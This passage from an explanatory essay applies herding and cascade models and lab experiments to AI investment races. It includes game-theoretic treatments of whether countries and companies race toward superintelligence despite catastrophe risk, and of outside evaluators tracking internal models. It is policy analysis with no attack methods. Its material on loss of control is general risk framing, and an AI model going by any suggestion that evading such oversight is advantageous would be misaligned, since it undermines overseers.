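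Talking can help prevent an arms race even when nobody can enforce a promise, and even though every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since it wants the other to stay unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, governments with very low costs of arming, which are committed to building, send a friendly message, and so do governments with high costs. Those in between send a hostile one, because they most want to know what the other side will do and are willing to alarm it to find out. If both messages are hostile, neither side builds, because each can tell that the other is not committed. If only one is hostile, both build. If both are friendly, high-cost governments hold back, because they know they are not facing an in-between government that might build out of fear. If committed governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost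 zero.

Some of the friendly messages are still lies. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Britain thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but Hitler never meant to keep the treaty.

### Managers and ministers who fear being wrong alone

In the earlier game, a company with q at 0.5 and D at zero should let its rival go ahead, because it would lose 15 on average by entering. Its chief executive might still choose to enter if the shareholders would pay the 40 and she would take the blame for missing out.

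*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the best-known model of this kind of reputational herding. In the model, managers who worry about their standing in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. This can be rational for the managers even though it is bad for society.

The model has two managers who decide in turn. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) explain that each manager may be smart or dumb and doesn't know which. Smart managers get useful signals about an investment, while dumb ones get noise. The job market judges how good the managers are from what each one chose and how the investment turned out. Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they look at the same evidence, whereas dumb managers' mistakes are unrelated.

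Suppose half of managers are smart. All smart managers see the same signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and each dumb manager in effect tosses a coin. The investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. The first manager invests, but the second has a discouraging signal. If everyone expects the second manager to follow whatever her signal, the market learns nothing about her when she invests and still puts her chance of being smart at 50 per cent. If she refuses, she reveals that her signal differed from the first manager's, so they can't both be smart. The market will then put her chance of being smart at 13 per cent if the investment succeeds, and at only 53 per cent if it fails, even though she was right and her colleague was wrong. Refusing gives her an average of 33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for following, so she invests.

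Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the shared mistakes act as a positive payoff externality, since they make it more rewarding to choose what others chose. They also show that reputational herding doesn't depend on shared mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein thought it did because they had considered only a special case, which in the symmetrical version of the model is an investment exactly as likely to succeed as to fail. If people already think success slightly more likely than failure, the second manager may follow the first even when smart managers' signals are independent. Either kind of herding can occur without the other, so evidence that executives fear for their reputations doesn't show that they have learned nothing from their competitors.

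The mechanism applies fairly naturally to the head of a technology company whose board can see what every competitor is spending. For ministers it is only an analogy, with voters, the press and party leaders in place of the job market. A minister who publishes an AI strategy along with thirty other countries risks little if the strategies achieve nothing. One who refuses would have to explain why every time a neighbouring country announced an AI investment. It is also much harder to tell whether a national strategy worked than whether an investment made money. When nobody can see the results, people can judge a minister only by whether she agreed with other ministers. In the example above, disagreement alone still cuts the second manager's standing from 50 to 33 per cent.

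Reputation could also affect who is willing to dissent. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models decision makers who herd less when they have a high reputation, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad result. In the model, herding increases when experts have highly correlated information, and the paper uses this to separate reputational herding from learning. It tests the theory by comparing award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability. An equivalent test for AI would check whether well-established executives and ministers stayed out more often than newcomers who had the same advice.

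### When the race itself is dangerous

So far, the worst outcome considered has been defeat by a rival. Many researchers also worry that developers might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant domain. Losing control would hurt the winner of the race as well as the loser. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Critics replied that each country would do better to keep racing no matter what the others did.

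*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if it paused, there is none. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the other country gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. In a catastrophe, both countries lose C. Racing against a country that has paused improves the chance of winning, especially when there is little uncertainty about who will win.

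These results come from applying the paper's formulas to two equally capable countries, with W at 1 and uncertainty at the lower of the two levels the paper illustrates. A country that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If C is below about 1.6, that chance of winning is tempting enough that both race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country does what it expects the other to do. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

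The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 is wide because pausing alone reduces the risk so little. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the other will probably win anyway, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12 per cent. Pausing also cuts that country's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent.

Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the winner is harder to predict. With W at 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. With W at 1 and twice as much uncertainty, they are 0.8 and 2.2.

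Two countries can behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. With W at 1 and the lower uncertainty, the leader will pause whatever the other does once C passes about 1.4, because it would probably win anyway. The country behind won't match a pause until C passes 3.6, because its best chance of winning is to race while the leader pauses.

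These figures show that racing is not automatically in a country's interest, but they are less useful as a forecast. The 15 per cent is an estimate from surveys of AI researchers, and both countries are assumed to agree on it and on C. The "pause" is milder than the word suggests, because one of the two countries still ends up with safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more than two competitors. They describe the uncertainty in the model as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins. In the earlier game's terms, q is 1 from the start, so neither country can learn from the other's entry that the technology is more promising than it had thought.

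Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because governments and the public increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since. This is weak evidence about C, because a government can open a safety institute for very little money and keep racing.

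In the middle range, where each country would pause if the other did, the outcome depends on trust. The heads of two leading AI companies have described a similar position. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

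*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes this exchange, models two companies that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. Each worries that the other may be a type that never stops, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the companies trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. With somewhat more trust, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. With still more trust, two companies both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever. Quicker news of a rival's stop doesn't always help, because a company then also has less to lose by continuing and waiting for the rival to stop first.

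In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a 5 per cent chance that the other side was committed to arming was enough to make both sides arm. It takes much more suspicion to make Fudenberg and Koh's companies race. With their illustrative values, and if one unit of time is a year, news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, and a race is certain only if each company thinks the other is more than 91 per cent likely to be unstoppable. If each puts that chance at 50 per cent, two companies that are willing to stop will race forever at most about 4 per cent of the time. Part of the difference comes from the invented numbers, which make racing so dangerous that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much. The companies can also respond when they learn that a rival has stopped, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's governments have to decide once, at the same time.

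## Why does entry come in waves, and what ends them?

In Banerjee's restaurant queue, and in the cascade of Ann, Bob and Carol, everyone decided in a set order. Companies and governments can usually choose when to enter, as well as whether to. An actor that wants to know what others think can therefore wait to see whether they enter, but if everyone waits, there are no entries to learn from.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

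*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models this problem. An unknown number of investors each find an opportunity, and the more investors who find one, the more likely it is that conditions are good. Each investor knows only about her own opportunity, and she can invest at once or wait to see who else invests. Nobody's investment affects what anyone else earns, so the only reason to wait is to learn from what others do.

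A version with two investors and invented numbers, adapted from Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, shows the value of waiting. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. Investing costs 60 and brings in 100 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Each investor has a 70 per cent chance of finding an opportunity in good conditions and a 30 per cent chance in bad ones. Dora, one of the investors, has found an opportunity, so she puts the chance of good conditions at 70 per cent. Investing now would give her an average profit of 10.

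She would do better if she knew whether Eric had found one too. There is a 58 per cent chance that he has. If so, the chance of good conditions is 84 per cent, and investing is worth about 24.5. If he hasn't, the chance is only 50 per cent and she should stay out. Knowing this before she decides would make her opportunity worth 14.2. Even if waiting costs her a tenth of her earnings, that leaves 12.8, which is more than the 10 she can expect from investing now.

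But Dora learns something only if Eric acts, and he is in the same position. She would wait if she were sure he would invest at once, and invest if she were sure he would wait. When both follow the same strategy, the only stable one is to invest at once with 78 per cent probability, which makes investing at once and waiting equally attractive.

Suppose Dora and Eric have both found an opportunity. There is a 61 per cent chance that they invest together and a 34 per cent chance that one invests and the other follows. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases both wait, and each takes the other's inaction as bad news. Dora's estimate of the chance of good conditions then falls to 58 per cent, just under the 60 she needs, so she never invests, and neither does Eric. If they had talked, they would have put that chance at 84 per cent.

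Dora and Eric each expect to earn 10, the same as if they couldn't see each other. Delay costs them as much as they gain by learning, as it does in Chamley and Gale's general model. If waiting cost them more than about 30 per cent of their earnings, both would invest immediately.

In a large group, investment starts slowly. Once a noticeable share of the group has invested, the rest can work out what conditions are like. Chamley and Gale found that the slow period therefore ends in either a surge or a collapse of investment, and that adding more potential investors only increases the number who wait. A sudden rush of entrants can result from slightly more early investment than usual, without any panic or technical breakthrough.

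This cannot explain a wave of mistaken entry, though. When there are many investors and waiting reduces their payoffs only slightly, they hardly ever invest in bad conditions, because they wait until they are almost sure conditions are good. Their typical mistake is to give up when conditions are good. A large group will rush into a bad investment only if waiting would greatly reduce their payoffs or they would learn very little from it.

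Chamley and Gale assumed that everyone follows the same strategy, but Wang (2011), in *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching*, lets investors take different roles. A small group decides on its own evidence while everyone else waits. If most of the group invest, everyone else follows, and if few do, everyone else stays out for good. If the result is in between, another small group decides. Investors' incentives determine the size of each group. If it were larger, even its members would prefer to wait and watch, and if it were smaller, its decisions would reveal too little to be worth waiting for.

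In Wang's example, there are 1,000 investors and the first group has five members. Five investments look like a poor start, but they mean that everyone in the first group chose to invest. Similarly, how much the first few national AI strategies encouraged other governments should have depended on how many governments had seriously considered one by then.

### Why free timing brings herds back

An earlier example showed that if Carol could choose how much to invest, others could infer her signal from the amount and no cascade of adoption would form. Market prices can also prevent a cascade. When investors trade projects, the price moves after every trade, so people with good signals keep acting differently from people with bad ones, and others keep learning from them. Companies building AI choose how much to spend, and many have share prices, so these seem to be serious objections to calling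 their spending herding.

*On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) shows that both objections depend on investors moving in a fixed order. With a fixed order, graded investment or market prices remove herds of investment, though herds of investors staying out survive because investing nothing looks the same whatever the investor's signal. Herds of investment return if investors can move whenever they like.

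In their model, one piece of news arrives each period and reaches one investor. Suppose it is good and she invests. The others infer what she knows and become more optimistic. They would still like to know the next piece of news, which might be bad, but they can learn it only from what its recipient does. If everyone else is about to invest now, the recipient will have invested before the news arrives, so her behaviour can't reveal it. Anyone who waited would lose a period's return and learn nothing about what others know, so they all invest at once. If the news were public, they would wait for more of it.

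A single good signal can therefore lead everyone to invest, even though they are free to wait and to choose how much to invest. This result holds only if investors lose little enough by waiting that the uninformed wait at the start, but enough that nobody waits just to fine-tune the amount. Investment must also be irreversible. A company that can cancel its next data centre, or skip the next generation of models, can make more use of late news than Chari and Kehoe's investors can.

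### When being second is costly

In a race, an investor who waits may lose the prize as well as time. **Preemption** means moving early to take an advantage before a rival can, and even a modest advantage can outweigh the value of waiting.

Suppose that Dora and Eric now compete. In good conditions, each earns 90 if they invest together, a lone investor earns 100, and one who invests after the other earns 80. If Eric will invest immediately whenever he has an opportunity, investing immediately is worth 5.1 to Dora, while waiting is worth at most 4.4, before the cost of delay. Both therefore invest immediately, and neither waits to learn from the other. They earn about half what they earned when they were not rivals.

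The advantage of entering first doesn't always outweigh the benefit of waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing a system shows everyone whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but the two systems have similar flaws, so a company that waits can learn from its rival's release. For a given first-mover advantage, both may release too early to maximise their joint profit if the systems are probably safe. At higher levels of risk, too few release to maximise joint profit because each hopes the other will go first, and at the highest levels neither does.

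Economists call the chance to invest later a real option because, like an option to buy a share, it has value. A company with no rivals should usually wait until a project is clearly profitable, since it can't undo the investment. A company that fears a rival will invest first moves sooner. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, how much sooner depends on what the company believes about its competitors' costs. It may wait as long as a monopolist would, or invest as early as the point where it expects only to break even, but no earlier.

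Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which it would. Two countries are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the other country gets a share, S, that Tan expects to be close to zero. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. On average:

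- the country that deploys gets (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I;
- the other gets SπV − (1−π)D.

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever (1−2S)πV is greater than I.

Suppose that I is 10, V is 25, S is zero, π is 80 per cent and D is 100. The country loses 10 on average if it deploys first and 20 if its rival does, so it deploys. If D is 200, the losses are 30 and 40, and it still deploys. Tan calls the range of V in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100 and from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, so a worse catastrophe widens it without deterring any country from deploying.

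The point at which countries deploy depends on I, S and π, while D affects only how much they expect to lose. Volatility, the usual reason for waiting in real-options models, has no effect. Tan explains that the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

The cancellation also requires that if one country holds back, the other deploys just as soon and just as dangerously. If there is some chance that the rival would hold back too, so that nobody deploys, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. With the same numbers, holding back is better if that chance is above 50 per cent when D is 100, above 25 per cent when D is 200, and above 5 per cent when D is 1,000. Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side can assume the other will accelerate. That may be true of some races,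 but it is an assumption about the rival that the mathematics neither supports nor refutes.

Tan adds a case in which a larger D makes countries deploy sooner. If a country thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, then with D at 200 it would deploy first even if the system earned it nothing, because it would expect to lose 50, compared with 60 if the rival went first. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of several AI companies, who have justified racing by saying that their rivals would be less careful.

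### Results, warnings and first movers

A surge may end because everyone who might enter has done so. It can end sooner if the early entrants get visibly poor results, as when the maize growers tasted their new crop. Smirnov and Starkov (2024), in *Designing Social Learning*, study buyers who review a product for later buyers. In their model, the only cascade that can form is one in which people stop buying. While people keep buying, their reviews add evidence, and buyers eventually learn if the product is bad. Once they stop, no new reviews arrive, so they may abandon a good product permanently.

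Because of this, completely honest reviews aren't best for the group. Suppose a product costs 50 and a mildly disappointing experience suggests that it is worth 48. An accurate review would save the next buyer 2, but people would then stop buying the product and learning about it. Smirnov and Starkov find that the best reviews are exact about very good and very bad experiences and vague about middling ones. If the same lukewarm review covers experiences that suggest 48 and others that suggest 53, the next person may still buy. They apply the argument to science, where publishing weak negative results could discourage researchers from pursuing a worthwhile question. The argument doesn't apply well to AI companies, because the reviewers in it want to help later buyers, and a company has little reason to help its rivals.

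Public evidence can stop people who are only copying one another, because a cascade rests on so little information. It does less after the kind of surge Chari and Kehoe describe, when those who hear the news have already committed their money. Tan predicts that "warning shots", accidents short of a catastrophe, will not slow down actors who fear a rival. That follows if these actors learn from an accident only how terrible a disaster would be. But they may also learn that the system is less likely to work safely, which matters in Tan's formula because an unsafe system earns its owner nothing. With V at 25 and I at 10, a country deploys only if it puts π, the chance that the system works safely, above 40 per cent.

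Making a few actors decide first, on their own evidence, would help in Wang's model as it did in Banerjee's. Groups like Wang's five investors form on their own. But in a two-period version of the model they are smaller than would be best for everyone, because their members ignore how much those waiting could learn from a larger group. The remedy is harder to apply in a race, because those told to wait may lose the prize.

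More accurate testing can speed up a race. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies whose own tests are poor have a good reason to wait and learn from a rival's release. When the tests are more informative than that release, a rival's entry makes a company keener to enter early, because by waiting it would now lose market share and learn little. Both companies may then release early only because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out".

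### Seeing what rivals are doing

Companies could also tell one another what they know. Chari and Kehoe find that investors have no reason to lie when the order of moves is fixed and nobody gains by being early. If early investors earn more, someone with good news may gain by reporting bad news to keep others out. A competitor's announcements are therefore a poor substitute for seeing what it is doing.

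In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two companies that see each other perfectly, and know that both are rational, always stop racing by a certain point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes also becomes a stable outcome, because a company that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival responded. With the paper's illustrative values, and one unit of time taken as a year, the average delay would have to be more than 15 years.

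When the companies distrust each other, faster news can do harm before it helps. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the companies may both stop at once or may race for ever. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. If it arrives faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

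Faster news makes it harder for the companies to stop on the same date, because each is more tempted to wait for the other. It also makes stopping first less risky. At this level of trust, moderately fast news is fast enough to prevent the joint stop but too slow to make stopping first attractive.

Stopping is final in that model, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company's capabilities get ahead of safety research. The companies can race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for pacing, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea.

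A company may use its best systems internally for some time before anyone else sees them. In the model, a company's capabilities become visible, earn money and create risk only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead for that whole period before its rival can respond.

The table applies the model's formulas to invented values. Developing at full speed raises a company's own profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's profit at a rate of 45 per cent a year. Companies discount future profit at 10 per cent a year, and safety advances at half their top speed.

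| Yearly risk of disaster once capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both companies can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None; they race even if the lag is tiny |
| 5% | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 12 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

In this model, shortening the lag never makes pacing harder, because both companies are known to be rational and one that slows down can speed up again when it sees that its rival has not. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster news could destroy a joint stop. Greater danger makes pacing easier here because a company that holds back can reduce the risk, whereas in Tan's model greater danger made no difference to the decision.

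Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. This would help most at intermediate levels of danger. If both companies think the risk is below 2.5 per cent a year, seeing each other's work won't persuade them to slow down. However long the lag, it is also a stable outcome for both companies to race, so an evaluator's reports may change nothing if each company already expects the other to race.

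## Do people in experiments follow others as the models predict?

Carol, third in line to decide on a technology, adopted it despite her own discouraging signal, though the odds in favour of adopting were only 32 to 28. Economists have put thousands of people in her position to see whether they would do the same.

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first of these experiments, described in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They chose one of two urns without telling the six participants which. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from the urn and then publicly guessing which urn it was. The ball pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Later participants knew the earlier guesses but not which balls the earlier participants had seen, and each participant earned money only for a correct guess.

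Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007), in *Herding with and without payoff externalities*, compare the results of a dozen such experiments. By their count, 92 per cent of Anderson and Holt's participants' guesses matched the theory. Many of those guesses were easy, though, because the participant's own ball agreed with the crowd. Among participants in a cascade whose own ball pointed the other way, 73 per cent followed the crowd.

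At this level of accuracy, about one cascade in five will settle on the wrong urn, even if everyone reasons well and people whose evidence is tied choose the urn their own ball suggests.

### How much evidence it takes

Participants may have a good reason to ignore the crowd, since the people who chose before them make mistakes. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, therefore pooled 13 experiments and calculated which choice would have earned the most given how people actually behaved. When following others was the better choice, most participants stuck with their own signal. On average, they abandoned it only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although they should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right.

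In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that this left participants in these situations with 53 per cent of the possible payoffs, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

Part of this stubbornness came from the method. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur in each experiment, although the participants knew the true accuracy. For four of the experimental set-ups, the estimates implied that the first person in line should go against her own signal, which can't be right when she has nobody to follow. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, also found that the method made simulated players look stubborn, even though these players judged the payoffs correctly apart from random slips.

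Ziegelmeyer and colleagues redid the analysis with the true accuracy, on nearly the same data (30,683 decisions by 2,948 people). In the new analysis, participants gave up their own signal when the chance that it was wrong reached about 61 per cent, or odds of roughly 1.6 to one. They followed others in 60 per cent of the cases where they should have, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. They earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have earned them, which is a more lenient measure than Weizsäcker's because even the best choice often loses.

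People still favour their own evidence, but by less than Weizsäcker thought. Even a modest bias can make cascades start later and go wrong less often. Suppose that signals are right 60 per cent of the time, and that everyone in Carol's queue is known to keep to their own signal until the chance that it is wrong passes 61 per cent. Bob now follows his own signal when his evidence is tied, instead of tossing a coin, so two adoptions reveal two encouraging signals. Combined with Carol's discouraging signal, they imply a 60 per cent chance that the technology is good. That is below her threshold, so she rejects it. A cascade now needs a lead of three instead of two, and it is wrong 23 per cent of the time instead of 37. Carol loses a little by rejecting a technology that is probably good, but her choice reveals her signal to the people behind her.

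If a company or ministry behaved like these participants and had done a serious study of its own, it would change its mind only after seeing more than a couple of others decide against its findings first.

### When other people's choices change the payoff

In those experiments, nobody's choice affected what anyone else earned. Drehmann and colleagues added such effects, known as payoff externalities, in a 2002 internet experiment. More than 2,400 people took part in the versions described here, and over 40 per cent of them held a doctorate or were studying for one. They included 267 consultants from McKinsey, which sponsored the experiment but had no influence on its design.

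The basic game was a longer version of Anderson and Holt's, usually with 20 people in a group. Each person chose between investments A and B, only one of which would succeed. A had a 55 per cent chance of succeeding. Before choosing, everyone saw the earlier choices and received a private tip that was right 60 per cent of the time. A correct choice earned ten tickets in a lottery with prizes of 1,000 euros, or restaurant vouchers for the consultants.

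Participants chose as the theory predicts only 66 per cent of the time. When a cascade had formed, just 34 per cent of those whose private tip contradicted it ignored the tip and followed the others. The experiment's uneven starting odds and longer queue of participants seem to explain much of the difference from earlier results. Among the first six people in each group, 82 per cent of choices matched the theory.

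Some of these apparent mistakes may have been sensible. In theory, a second person with a tip for B should choose A if the first person chose A, because the two tips cancel out and A was more likely from the start. Only 18 per cent did so. But 46 per cent of first movers with a tip for B had also chosen A, so the first choice was weak evidence of the first person's tip. Allowing for this, the chance that A was right was slightly below one half, which made B the slightly better choice.

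The consultants were more independent still. When their own tip contradicted a cascade, they followed the cascade only 16 per cent of the time, even though they knew everyone else in the group was a consultant. This rose to 52 per cent when they could see the earlier tips as well as the choices. For other participants, it rose only from 34 to 41 per cent. The consultants apparently distrusted their colleagues' reasoning more than the tips it was based on.

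They played only this basic game, with and without visible tips. The other participants also played four versions in which their earnings depended on one another:

- In "network", each person received a bonus for everyone in the group who made the same choice, as with software that is more useful when others have it.
- In "follower", the bonus came only from people who chose later, much as a scientist gains citations when others take up the same subject.
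- In "early bird", each person paid a charge for every earlier person who had made the same choice, as in a crowded restaurant.
- In "hipster", each person paid for earlier people who had made the same choice and received a bonus for later ones, as in fashion or a pyramid scheme.

The bonus or charge was usually 0.4 tickets per person, though some network and hipster groups played with a full ticket.

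Early bird tests whether crowding can break a cascade. Suppose the first person has a tip for A and chooses it. The second and third should choose A whatever their tips, so their choices reveal nothing. The fourth has a tip for B, which cancels the first person's tip and leaves A with a 55 per cent chance. Choosing A would win 5.5 tickets on average but cost 1.2 in charges, leaving 4.3. Choosing B would win 4.5 and cost nothing, so the fourth person chooses B. With a tip for A, the fourth person would have chosen A despite the charge, so the choice reveals the tip and later people can learn from it. Similarly, in the earlier race for a prize of 100, the third company's entry was better evidence than the second's.

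The table shows how often groups changed direction. A run is an unbroken series of identical choices, so more runs mean shorter herds.

| Version | Groups | Average number of runs in 20 choices | Groups that split exactly 10–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, bonus of 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 0% |
| Network, bonus of 0.4 | 12 | 8.6 | 0% |
| Follower | 26 | 9.6 | 8% |
| Basic game | 63 | 9.8 | 9% |
| Early bird | 26 | 10.4 | 27% |
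| Hipster, 0.4 per person | 12 | 11.9 | 50% |
| Hipster, 1 per person | 6 | 12.3 | 83% |

Crowding changed behavior in the predicted direction. Early-bird groups ended evenly split about three times as often as groups in the basic game. They had only slightly more runs, but herds in the basic game were already so short that crowding could not shorten them much further.

Rewards for making the same choice had a stronger effect. When participants earned a bonus of one ticket for each other person who chose the same investment, the majority after two people nearly always matched the final majority, though only six groups played this version. Agreeing with all 19 others was worth 19 tickets, almost twice as much as being right, so a participant could sensibly join the majority while believing it had chosen the worse investment. These groups most resemble companies that enter a race because staying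 out gets worse as others enter. The groups with this bonus also produced the longest herds, although their members had no better evidence than participants in other groups.

### Looking back but not ahead

In the follower version, people who choose early should consider what later people will do. Drehmann and colleagues show that in one stable outcome the first 15 people all choose A, even those with tips for B, because A is the favourite and each wants to be on the side that later people join. Participants instead behaved much as they did in the basic game, where later choices didn't matter. Hipster groups also behaved like early-bird groups, as if their members noticed the charge for earlier people and overlooked the bonus from later ones.

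Drehmann and colleagues conclude that people mostly react to their predecessors and ignore their successors. The evidence is good but not conclusive. They compared how evenly groups were split at the end and found no significant difference within either pair, but there were only 18 hipster groups. The follower groups also settled sooner than those in the basic game, with a correlation of 0.71 between the majority after five people and the final majority, compared with 0.23 in the basic game. This might mean some people were looking ahead.

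If companies are similarly short-sighted, more of them will enter a race than should. In the earlier example with D at 100, the first company expected to gain 30 if it raced alone and to lose 40 if a second company joined. A board that counted only the rivals already in the race would see the gain and miss the loss. Expected participation has to include rivals who have yet to move, and participants in this experiment seem to have easily forgotten them. But a board has more time than the 15 minutes or so that participants spent on the whole experiment, and it can ask its staff to work out how competitors will respond.

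### Copying people who know no more than you do

Another experiment studied imitation when no evidence was hidden. In *Learning Through Imitation*, groups of eight spent 20 rounds guessing whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Each person saw a new ball every round. In some groups, people could see all the balls the others had seen. In others, they could also see all the earlier guesses.

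Other people's guesses contained no extra evidence, since anyone could count the balls. Yet people who saw the guesses were right about 5 per cent more often than people who saw only the balls. They relied on the guesses mainly when the count was close, and mostly ignored them when one colour was well ahead. When the count was close, they chose the more frequent colour 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw only the balls.

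People made mistakes in interpreting the evidence, and other people's guesses helped correct them. Two companies with access to the same published AI research could help each other in the same way. Even if one knew that its competitor had no secret results, it might learn from the competitor's investment how another group of experts interpreted the public ones.

People who follow others may count the same judgement several times. *Learning Through Imitation* describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people chose in groups of four after seeing the choices of earlier groups. People in the third group saw eight choices, but the second group's choices already reflected the first group's. To avoid counting the first group's evidence too often, people in the third group should have given some of the choices they saw negative weight. People rarely did this, and on average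 they would have done much better by ignoring everybody else.

Participants also tend to trust long cascades more than short ones, although in theory a cascade's length shouldn't matter. Drehmann and colleagues cite a review by Kübler and Weizsäcker, who found this tendency in five of six experiments. Real herds may therefore start less easily than the models predict and be harder to stop once they are long.

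Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, found that participants copied better-informed neighbours too little. In one version of the internet experiment, participants could see how much their predecessors had earned in earlier, unrelated rounds, and they were especially likely to follow the highest earner. Everyone's tip was equally accurate, so in theory past earnings were irrelevant. In practice, the top earners chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for participants in general, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes.

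### What carries over to boards and cabinets

One objection to these experiments is that their participants were mostly amateurs playing for small prizes. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) compared professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students over more than 1,500 decisions. They found that the professionals were better at judging the quality of public evidence, and that only the students behaved differently when they stood to lose money rather than gain it. According to Drehmann and colleagues, the professionals, like the consultants, followed cascades less often than the students. They still followed some, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that investors sometimes follow other people's mistakes instead of their own signals.

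These results make it less likely that a board would abandon a careful study just because two competitors had reached a different conclusion. But many boards and cabinets have no such study, so the bias towards one's own signal gives them little protection against herding. Every participant in the basic experiments got a free signal and knew exactly how accurate it was. A minister considering an AI strategy may have no useful evidence of her own, and may not know whether another country's advisers are better than hers.

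Boards and cabinets can pay for more evidence, but watching others may affect what they investigate. Bigoni, Boldrini and colleagues, in *The Choices of Others*, let participants investigate two options at a cost, sometimes after seeing another person's final choice. Many who saw a choice investigated that option first. Seeing the other person's choice improved efficiency overall. Similarly, a company might study frontier models thoroughly because its competitors had invested in them, without ever studying another use of the money as closely.

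More time could also help, but most of these experiments fixed the order in which people chose, so they don't show whether a board would use the time to learn from others or hurry to enter first. Practice may also matter. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that in an experiment of their own with almost 20,000 decisions, participants' bias towards their own signals nearly disappeared. They recommend letting participants face many such decisions, but a company decides whether to enter the frontier race only once or twice.

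Higher stakes don't necessarily make an executive behave more like the people in the models, because the money at stake usually belongs to someone else. Participants in these experiments kept what they won, and nobody could fire them for being wrong when everyone else was right. The consultants might have been less independent if they'd had to explain to a client why they hadn't chosen A when every competitor had.

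The internet experiment also left out the threat that matters most in a race, which is being harmed by a rival's victory. Everyone had to choose A or B, so nobody could stay out, and one person's picking the winning investment did not reduce anyone else's payoff. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would enter a contest at an expected loss because they feared a rival's victory, as the two companies did when q was 0.3 and D was 200.

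## Do firms invest in AI because they learn that competitors do?

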